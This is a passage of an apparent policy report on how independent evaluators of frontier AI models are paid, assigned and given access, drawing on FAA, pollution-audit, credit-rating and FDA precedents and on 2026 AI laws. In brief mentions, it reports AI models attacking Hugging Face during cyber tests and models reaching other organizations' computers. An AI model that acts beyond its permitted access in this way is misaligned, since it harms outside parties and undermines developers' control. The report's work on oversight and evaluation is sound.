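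The FAA has acted earlier in other cases. In June 2003 it ordered new insulation blankets for certain Boeing 767s because the old ones could block airflow if a cargo door failed, which might make the floor collapse as in the DC-10. The order covered 296 American aircraft, and the FAA describes it as preventive. The agency depended on Boeing in 2003 about as much as it had depended on McDonnell Douglas in 1972. But it already knew about the 346 deaths in the DC-10 case, and blankets are cheap, so this shows only that dependence does not always cause delay.

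The NTSB's recommendations would allow a fairer comparison, since about half became directives and very few, adopted or not, were followed by a crash. Researchers could use them to test whether the FAA rejected expensive recommendations more often than cheap ones of equal benefit, and whether it was more lenient towards the manufacturers it worked with most closely. Experiments that change who pays an auditor, like those researchers have run on environmental audits, avoid the problem altogether.

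Disasters are still good evidence about how influence works. The FAA's unissued directive and the Japanese request for a justification show ways of exerting influence that interviews and press reports can rarely document. These two cases cannot establish how often such influence occurs when no accident follows.

### What carries over to AI

The reliance on companies' knowledge applies most clearly to AI. Developers know their models better than any evaluator does, just as TEPCO knew its reactors better than NISA did. Officials who must also promote the industry, as CAISI's parent department does, face the same conflict that the FAA faced in 1972. Contracts that let a developer decide what an evaluator may publish closely resemble the confidentiality of BRE's test results.

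The DC-10 case also suggests judging a voluntary fix by its strength as well as its speed. McDonnell Douglas offered the plate within three weeks, which looked prompt and made a directive seem unnecessary. An AI developer could likewise respond to an incident with a quick, modest change to its tests, and an evaluator or regulator might then stop asking for the better one.

Other features of the DC-10 case fit AI poorly. Anyone with a DC-10 and a way to measure force could check whether the handle closed when it shouldn't, and the result stayed valid for years. Evaluators have no test that simple for whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and the model may be off the market before they agree on one. Waiting for better evidence is therefore easier to defend in AI, but a 20-month delay also does more damage because it can span several generations of models.

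A faulty AI model is easier to withdraw than a faulty aircraft. The FAA had to rely on airlines to modify each aircraft, and at least one aircraft flew without a modification that its records said had been made. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, so a binding order would take effect faster. This is no longer true once the developer has published the weights.

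Like nuclear operators, AI developers can suffer some of the consequences of each other's accidents. Anthropic, for example, halted its own cyber tests after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A much worse accident would probably bring strict rules for every developer. But developers compete for the same customers, while most American nuclear operators in 1979 had regional monopolies and could share their methods without losing sales. Developers also have no legal duty to help pay for a rival's accident, and no common insurer raises their premiums after a bad evaluation. An INPO for AI would start without two of the incentives that made operators want a strict INPO, and most countries have no regulator that could shut a developer down.

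## Does it help to change who pays and who chooses the evaluator?

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at some factories and left the arrangement unchanged at the others. This comparison comes closer to answering the question than the accident cases, which can't show whether BRE would have tested walls more honestly if someone other than the manufacturers had paid it.

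### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and smoke. The written rules look strict. The regulator can withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate, no audit firm may check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that submits no audit risks losing its water and electricity.

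Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Industry had gone to court to abolish the audit scheme, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples.

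The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. At 233 of them, chosen at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
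- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were in the two groups.

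Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many auditors seem to have invented figures just below the limit. For dust and soot from boilers, they reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

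Pollution also fell: six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than in the ordinary group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

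The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator cut off power or threatened closure in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. AI developers would likewise have little to fear from an honest evaluation if no government or customer acted on its findings.

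### Which part of the treatment worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because every treated plant received all of them. Duflo and colleagues offer two clues about which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but the researchers did not randomize the timing of that bonus. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they now expected checks there, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

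They expect the parts of the Gujarat reform to work poorly alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business, which would counteract the effect of checks. The Gujarat results therefore don't prove that a pooled fund alone would work for AI evaluators.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also measured results for only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

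Gujarat's regulator had helped to run the experiment, and its leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012. The changes took effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), one of the study's funders. So even a regulator with evidence from plants it regulates took two to three years to put a costlier practice into effect after approving it.

### When bond issuers pay for their ratings

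Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the bonds' issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and about the same afterwards. The increase was limited to bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it expected higher fees or the issuer's credit was weaker.

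This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since S&P chose when to switch and other things may have changed at the same time. The comparison with Moody's accounts for changes that affected both agencies equally. A higher rating also isn't necessarily a worse one, since S&P may have been too strict when investors paid.

Companies that deserve higher ratings should default less often. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to put pressure on the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. These results fit the worry that an AI evaluator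 may become more lenient towards a developer it has worked with for years.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for ratings. It points out that even among mortgage securities in the 2008 financial crisis, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years, and it concludes that issuer payment gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. The default pattern shows that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, but not that each rating matched the actual risk of default. If top-rated securities default 5 percent of the time and poorly rated ones 30 percent, the order is right, but investors who took the top rating to mean almost no risk will still lose a lot of money.

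Having investors pay for ratings can also distort them. Some investors want risky bonds, which pay more interest, but must hold extra capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they benefit if an agency rates a risky bond highly. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suggests that it was catering to these investors.

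Anthropic pays Faculty directly, much as issuers pay credit rating agencies. The evidence on ratings is a good reason to worry about such arrangements, though it does little to show that other payers would want accurate evaluations.

### Drug fees and deadlines

Since 1992 US law has required drug companies to pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of new drugs. A company can't take its application to a more lenient agency or withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision, so these fees are very different from those that BRE's customers paid.

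The fees came with deadlines. The FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The law did not require the agency to meet these goals, but average review times still fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, partly because the fees paid for more reviewers. The faster reviews benefited patients who needed the drugs as well as the companies.

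In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before an FDA review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that received more time. FDA staff disputed the data and said the agency's own records did not show this pattern. Carpenter's team corrected its data and still found the pattern, and he found it again in a 2012 study with other co-authors.

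The dispute is more about deadlines than fees. Reviewers might have rushed in the last weeks before a deadline, or they might have needed those weeks because the drugs were hard to judge, in which case a later deadline would not have made the drugs safer. Neither study compared the FDA with and without fees while holding everything else constant.

However, the deadlines show that an industry can win concessions in return for fees that individual companies cannot withhold. Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. AI developers could likewise accept a compulsory fee on condition that evaluators finish within 30 days. Evaluators would then have secure funding but still could not adopt tests that take longer.

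### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that would keep developers from choosing their evaluators. Developers would pay fees in advance, based on the size and complexity of the work. A fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. The administrator would sit within the body that designates IVOs but be governed separately, without developers or IVOs taking part. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget, and outside accountants would check its books every year.

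The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- evaluations, matched to the expertise each one needs;
- a protected reserve for repeat tests and for investigating incidents, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto;
- shared methods, training and support for new evaluators;
- public reports of combined findings;
- administration, including security, appeals and reviews of performance.

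The reserve would pay for back-checks, and the account for shared methods could pay for work that no single developer would fund. One example is measuring how long humans take on the long tasks for which METR is missing times, since every developer's evaluations could use that data.

The proposal differs from the Gujarat reform in how it assigns and pays evaluators. Evaluators would submit plans, and a committee would either rotate the work among those that qualified or choose between their bids. Evaluators would be paid for reaching agreed milestones and following their approved plans, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Reviews of their past work would affect their later assignments.

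Bidding could discourage costlier practices if the administrator sets the minimum standard too low. Suppose the administrator considers six weeks of testing adequate, and one evaluator offers six weeks for $1 million while another offers six months for $4 million. Both qualify, and the cheaper one has the advantage when the committee compares costs. Kalkar and colleagues don't want the committee to choose on price alone, but an administrator that wants six months of testing would do better to require it from the start.

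They draw on several existing bodies, none of which does everything they propose.

| Body | Who pays | What limits the payer's control | What it would leave unsolved in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), US | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | Companies that don't pay face legal action | Companies still hire their own auditors |
| "Skilled person" reviews, UK | The financial firm under review | The regulator can appoint the reviewer | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer itself |
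| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust it cannot revoke | Trustees must agree before a member's contract ends | Meta decides whether to add money |
| International Accord on garment factory safety | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Brands pay into a common budget | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and the motor industry | Independent committees oversee and review the research | It studies air pollution and does not check individual companies' products |

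The PCAOB is a good precedent for collecting money but a poor one for assigning evaluators, because it oversees public companies' auditors without choosing them. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. The British reviews are a closer precedent, because the regulator can appoint the reviewer and make the firm pay. An AI regulator could start the same way by ordering a few reviews after serious incidents, without waiting for a fund that covers every model.

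Meta funds its Oversight Board in advance through a trust. The trust started with $130 million over six years, and Meta can't take the money back because it dislikes a ruling. But once the money runs low, the board depends on Meta for more. A trust for AI evaluators would therefore protect them less as they came closer to needing another contribution.

A pooled fund would remove much of the pressure that comes from repeat business. In the earlier example, the evaluator expected to lose $250,000 by testing thoroughly. It would no longer risk that loss if the fund's administrator assigned future work without asking the developer.

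### How often someone must repeat a test

Removing a reason to please developers doesn't give an evaluator a reason to spend more on testing, but back-checks and the vigilant payment can.

Suppose an evaluator can save $200,000 by skipping a test and would lose $1 million in future work if someone caught it. If the chance of being caught is p, skipping doesn't pay when

p × $1,000,000 > $200,000

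so p must be above 0.2. More than one case in five must be caught. The required chance is the saving divided by the loss, so it depends heavily on how much future work the evaluator expects. An evaluator with $5 million at stake needs only a chance above 4 percent, while one with $250,000 at stake needs a chance above 80 percent. The administrator should therefore check new and small evaluators more often, even if they are no less honest than established ones.

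Repeating a test is not the same as catching a skipped one. Because AI models' answers vary, an honest evaluator may fail a back-check, and one that guessed may pass. Let b be the share of tests that someone repeats, d the chance that a repeat exposes an evaluator that skipped the test, and f the chance that it wrongly condemns one that did the work. Skipping then costs b × d × $1 million on average, but honest work also costs b × f × $1 million. The evaluator does the test if the difference exceeds the saving:

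b × (d − f) × $1,000,000 > $200,000

With d at 90 percent and f at 10 percent, the administrator must repeat more than 25 percent of tests. If each test costs $200,000, repeating them at about that rate adds about $50,000 to the average cost per test, which seems affordable. An honest evaluator would also expect to lose $25,000 per test through bad luck, and its fee would have to cover that.

Poor reproducibility changes the answer considerably. If d is 60 percent and f is 30 percent, the administrator must repeat more than two thirds of tests, and an honest evaluator expects to lose $200,000 per test, as much as the test costs. Few good evaluators would accept these terms. The administrator would do better to spend the money first on recording exact prompts, scoring rules and model versions, or to check whether the evaluator did the work instead of whether a repeat test gives the same result.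 Logs can show that an evaluator ran 3,000 attempts even if a second set of 3,000 has a different success rate.

An administrator can't simply apply Gujarat's 20 percent recheck rate to AI evaluations. Auditors in Gujarat submitted many readings, and their bonuses depended on an average across nine pollutants, so one odd result mattered little. An AI evaluator might complete only four large evaluations in a year. At a rate of 25 percent, the administrator would repeat just one of them, and the evaluator could lose future work because of a single unlucky result.

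### Donors, taxpayers, insurers and customers

Donors can fund an evaluator within weeks, without a new law. Their money also lets an evaluator such as METR turn down bad terms without going bankrupt. But donors can lose interest, and those who know enough about AI to fund its evaluation may have investments or friends in the industry. Donations don't grow automatically with the number of models. Philanthropy therefore suits new methods and occasional independent checks better than a test of every major release. Brundage and colleagues want donors, investors, insurers and AI companies to fund studies of how good the evaluators are. Such studies would be a cheap way to start back-checks before any fund exists.

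Taxes can fund regular testing, so that an evaluator doesn't need money from developers or donors. But the evaluator then depends on politicians, who may cut its budget or tell it not to examine certain risks. Government pay limits also make it harder to hire people whom developers also want to hire. Kalkar and colleagues object that taxpayers would be paying to check products that companies profit from. A legislature could meet that objection by taxing developers, but if the money went into the general budget, evaluators would still have to ask for it every year.

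Insurers have a more direct reason to want accurate tests, because they lose money when an insured model causes harm. In the earlier example, three months of testing cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by 2 percentage points. If the insurer's policy covered at most $500 million, the tests would save it only $10 million on average. The insurer would pay $2 million for a better evaluation, but it would not insist on a three-month wait that cost the developer $150 million, even though the wait would be worth that cost to society. Insurers could therefore speed up the adoption of moderately expensive practices but would do less for the most expensive ones.

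Developers must also want or need the insurance, as American nuclear operators did. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and require developers that sell to the government to have insurance that explicitly covers those risks.

Customers might pay for evaluations, since they use the model, but each would prefer that another customer pay because one public report serves them all. Large customers such as banks could share the cost, and governments could require an evaluation before they buy a model, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

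Customers don't always want a strict evaluation either. Suppose a regulator lets banks use only models that have passed an outside test. A bank that wants a cheap model approved quickly has a reason to hire a lenient evaluator, much as some investors benefit from generous bond ratings. The bank also cares only about its own use of the model, so it would probably pay to learn whether the model misjudges loan applications, but not whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

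### Who controls the administrator?

Developers can capture a fund administrator too. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude developers from its governance but let them give technical advice on requests for proposals, which could influence what evaluators test. A few large developers would also provide most of the money, so they could lobby together for lower fees or shorter tests.

Capture can also happen through staff. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB employees helped the accounting firm KPMG obtain confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG then revised some of the audit files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams. AI evaluators could prepare for back-checks in the same way if they learned which tests the administrator had selected.

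A single fund that pays and assigns evaluators would concentrate power, even if its administrator were honest. An evaluator that offends one developer today can still work for others, but if it offended the only fund, it might lose all its work. Evaluators might therefore avoid criticizing the administrator's methods, including a minimum testing period that was too short. Other sources of money would reduce this risk, which is a reason to keep some philanthropic funding after a compulsory fund exists. It would also help if the administrator published its reasons for each assignment and allowed appeals.

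### Can random assignment find the right expert?

Assigning auditors at random worked in Gujarat because the work was fairly standard and there were many auditors, with 42 firms working at the study's plants in the first year. AI evaluation needs rarer and more varied skills. If only three of twelve evaluators understand virology, a draw among all twelve would pick an evaluator who doesn't for a test of biological weapons risk three times out of four.

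The administrator could avoid this by first deciding who is competent for each kind of test and then choosing among them by lottery. Three competent evaluators would be enough to remove the developer's choice, and each would have a one in three chance of getting the next job whether or not its last report pleased the developer. The committee that Kalkar and colleagues prefer could take finer differences in experience into account than a lottery could, but developers and evaluators would have more reason to lobby it.

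Having an administrator assign evaluators is less effective when only one organization can do a test well. The administrator has no one else to assign, so it can't credibly threaten to withhold future work after a failed back-check. In that case, training a second evaluator would do more to keep the first one honest than increasing the number of checks.

An assigned evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where learning about the client is expensive, as in financial auditing. Mählmann's results are a reason not to let the relationship continue indefinitely. A fixed term of perhaps three years that the developer could not extend or cut short would let the evaluator use what it had learned without having to earn a renewal.

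### Money without access

Gujarat's auditors mostly needed to enter the plant and take samples from a pipe or chimney. If an AI developer gives an evaluator access to its model five days before release, the evaluator has only those five days for pre-release testing, even with unlimited money from a neutral fund.

A fund would therefore help most with practices held back by a lack of money and staff. It could pay for a laboratory trial with 600 participants using a public model, or hire experts to time long tasks. But the developer could still refuse longer testing before release or deeper access, even if the fund paid for the work. The fund also would not ease METR's concern about being invited back, which has nothing to do with fees.

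Back-checks have the same weakness, because a developer could withdraw the version of the model that the first evaluator tested. Unless a law or contract required the developer to keep that version available, the administrator might be unable to repeat the test even if it had the money.

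## Can law and contract secure access and publication?

A law, or a contract the developer has signed, can require a developer to give evaluators access to its model and allow the results to be published. A neutral fund can't require either. At the end of 2026, the European Commission had the legal power to demand access to a model. In the United States, only Illinois had required outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and that requirement takes effect in 2028.

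The table is current as of the end of 2026. The two federal proposals create no duties until Congress passes them, so their rows describe what each would change.

| Law or agreement | Outside evaluation | Choice of evaluator | Access | Publication | Costlier practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At the Commission's discretion | Commission | Commission can compel it | Commission, within confidentiality rules | State-of-the-art tests, which the developer may run itself |
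| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Promised for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Developer | Promised by developers that sign | Developer publishes summaries where needed | Strong elicitation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | Developer | Right to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Developer redacts, but must publish | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary | The company that wants an audit | No right | The audited company receives the report | None |
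| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary pilot | State selects up to five bodies | No right over a company that stays out | No duty on a company that stays out | State sets the risk standards |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Would be compulsory every six months for the largest developers | Evaluators would need a licence through the Commerce Department | No right yet | By contract, as now | CAISI would develop standards |
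| Great American AI Act (draft) | Would be compulsory twice a year | Developers would hire evaluators licensed by CAISI | No right yet | By contract, as now | None yet |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | No legal rule | No right | No legal rule | None that anyone can enforce |

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods and try to break the models' safeguards, but they may do this testing themselves. The Commission can carry out its own evaluation if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code.

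A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, four times what a three-month delay cost the developer in the earlier example. A fine of that size could change a developer's decision.

But the Commission doesn't have to evaluate every model, and developers don't need its approval to release one. An evaluator that has five days with a new model today gets no extra time from the Act unless the Commission intervenes.

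The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, covers more ordinary cases. Developers that sign it promise to let qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a lot because qualified evaluators are scarce, and a developer that offers poor terms is more likely to find none. The code also sets a standard for elicitation: tests must draw out at least as much from a model as a realistic attacker could. This comes closer to requiring a costlier practice than anything in American law.

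### What Illinois will audit

From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks, and to hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

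The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any important deviations and assesses internal controls, such as whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. It doesn't have to test a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reviews based on documents cover the design that a company intended, which may differ from how its systems behave under stress, and can't go as deep as hands-on attempts to break a model.

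Developers also write much of what the auditor checks. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum. Suppose one developer promises evaluators 60 days with each new model, another promises 10, and both give them 40. Only the first has broken its framework. Making voluntary promises legally binding is useful, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that runs short of time can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

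The auditor has a right to all materials that are "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. This is more access than most evaluators have now. But because the audit concerns compliance, a developer could argue that the auditor doesn't need the model itself. The audit provisions name nobody who could settle that dispute quickly. The developer may also ban copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises.

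The law's main advantage over a private contract is that it makes publication compulsory. The developer must publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. The state receives the same redacted copy. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to it. The drafters exempted any full reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so they did expect officials to obtain some.

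METR's contract with Anthropic lets it question redactions in public. That is better than the terms the Illinois General Assembly set for auditors, which include no such right and let developers bind auditors to confidentiality.

The state attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, the Daily Herald reported. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost the developer $150 million, or about $1.7 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than the cost of two days of delay. Bad publicity or many violations might worry a developer more.

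Lawmakers revised SB 315 to clarify what an audit should include and how auditors must protect proprietary information, in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. A developer therefore helped shape the audit, but so did the agency that will receive the reports. Lawmakers also postponed the bill's start from 2027 to 2028, but the Daily Herald doesn't attribute the delay to any of those who raised concerns.

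### Titles for evaluators in California and Connecticut

California's SB 813 creates an official designation for evaluators, "independent verification organization" (IVO), but gives them no right to evaluate any developer. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for revoking the designation, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. An IVO's yearly report to the legislature covers its methods and funding and need not discuss any model, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

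An IVO may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but it can't depend on that company operationally. If METR applied, the agency would have to decide whether having six employees work on Anthropic's computers counts as operational dependence. A strict reading would exclude the evaluators with the deepest access.

Under an earlier version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model had a certificate, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. Without the presumption, developers have less reason to pay for an evaluation, but also less reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Another version covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers dropped that provision,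 which might have rewarded more demanding tests, and the final law covers only audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

The companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who conducts covered audits to register from January 2029, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. Auditors may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version extended the ban to 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version lets auditors apply as soon as the audit ends, unless the agency decides that hoping for the job had already compromised the audit.

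Connecticut's pilot is smaller and covers both AI systems in use and the companies behind them. The state can select up to five IVOs to assess systems against state standards. A company that passes can obtain what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" for civil lawsuits, a version of the reward that California weakened. Whether this reward draws companies to strict or lenient evaluators will depend on how carefully the state selects the IVOs.

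### Two proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act turns one part of the draft Great American AI Act into a separate bill. Its half-yearly assessments would apply to "very large" developers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, counted with their affiliates over the preceding 36 months. A company that spent $9 billion would be exempt however dangerous its model was, though the threshold does protect small companies from costs they could not afford.

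Representatives introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

The audits in the longer draft would resemble those in Illinois. Cybersecurity Dive reported that licensed IVOs would check whether developers comply with the draft's transparency rules. If an IVO discovered a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it to CAISI or face a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The penalty for not reporting one hazard would be less than the cost of a day's delay in the example.

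The draft could also override three existing state laws on frontier developers (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Illinois, by contrast, lets developers comply with its law by following a federal one, but only if the federal audits are at least roughly as strict as its own. If Congress passed weaker audits and overrode the states, no American government could require more than the federal minimum.

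### Terms that evaluators want

Evaluators have tried to fill these gaps with contract terms. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. METR's October proposals add private interviews with staff and prompt publication. No law requires developers to accept the standard or the proposals, so both depend on evaluators refusing worse terms, which is difficult if another evaluator will accept them.

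The researchers' open letter on embedded evaluators is stricter about other business with frontier AI companies than any of the American laws. Illinois bans only a "financial interest" and doesn't define the term, so a developer could argue that a large consulting contract isn't one. AB 1405 comes closer by excluding business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, but someone must still judge which ones would. The letter's rule is easier to apply, but it excludes most large consulting firms from a field that is already short of specialists.

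Reporting what an evaluator could not test is the least demanding of the proposed terms. Kalkar and colleagues want each evaluator to record a plan before it starts and to separate in its report what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. An evaluator might plan ten tests but run only six because the developer won't provide a version of the model without safeguards. If the model passes all six, reporting that it "passed every test" would be true but misleading. Adding that four planned tests could not be run reveals no trade secret and shows readers that the developer refused something. A developer that wants a clean report then has a reason to allow the other four tests.

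Someone also has to prevent evaluators from asking for more than they need. In the same proposal, the body that designates IVOs checks whether each request is proportionate, much as European law requires researchers who want data from large online platforms to show that they need it. A developer that objects must suggest an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a final, binding decision.

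Arbitration could make short test periods even shorter. If an evaluator has 30 days, asks for further access on day 3 and gets a ruling on day 23, it has only a week left to use any access it wins. Pausing the test period during a dispute, and delaying the release by the same amount, would solve this. A 20-day dispute would then cost the developer in the example about $33 million, so it would probably settle trivial disputes quickly. But an evaluator could also impose that cost by making unreasonable demands, so the plan and a deadline for the arbitrator would matter.

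The right to audit one organization may not help if another holds the evidence. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company to answer requests for its automated system's data. The agency failed to give the state's auditor general complete data on time, which hurt the audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want developers to share information with anyone officially evaluating a product built on their models. The EU AI Act already requires developers to give some technical information to companies that build on their models.

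### Protecting people who test in good faith

Someone who tests a released model without permission may breach its terms of use, and the developer can close their account or sue. Developers that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators, but only those they admit after a release. These evaluators must not misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the developer's policy on disclosing flaws.

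The draft Great American AI Act would go much further and make IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding without fearing that the developer would sue, but people harmed by a careless test might also be unable to sue. Irregular, for example, says its models reached other organizations' computers through human error and poor coordination, neither of which is wilful. Those organizations might have no claim against a licensed IVO that made the same mistakes. Fear of lawsuits also kept the big accounting firms careful, and immunity would remove that pressure from AI evaluators. A narrower protection would avoid most of these problems by blocking only the developer's claims over findings that the evaluator had reasonable grounds to publish.

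Employees who answer evaluators' questions also need protection, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals suggests. AB 1405 addresses a different problem, retaliation by an auditor against its own staff. The table of contents of the draft federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists a section on whistleblowers. But an engineer who explains a log file to an evaluator may not think of that as whistleblowing, and a court may not either. A contract could solve this more simply if the developer named the employees who may speak to the evaluator and agreed not to punish them for answering questions within the agreed scope.

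### The developers' case for limits

Developers' main reasons to limit evaluators' access are to protect trade secrets, maintain security, prevent misuse and avoid delay. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to get only the information they need, and only after they prove they can protect it. It also warns that repeating a test exactly can reveal a company's techniques, or may need infrastructure that the company can't share safely.

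Contract terms can address most concerns about trade secrets. An evaluator that reads documents in a controlled room and takes no copies can still conclude that a safeguard doesn't work, and narrow redactions can remove the technical details from its report. If the developer had a right to approve the whole report, it could also block conclusions that reveal no trade secrets.

The security concern is harder to dismiss, because a stolen copy of a model's weights can't be recalled. Vetting evaluators and keeping the weights on the developer's servers reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiments suggest that evaluators can also run some tests with less access. A developer that lets evaluators see one of the model's inner layers therefore has a better case for withholding the weights than one that provides only the model's answers.

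The risk of misuse is a reason to keep some findings, such as a way to make a weapon, from the public, but not from everyone. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer and the body that oversees evaluators. Regulators and courts would see it when a fault needs correcting, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. This proposal addresses the developers' concern better than the Illinois rule, because an official who sees only the redacted copy can't check whether the redactions were justified.

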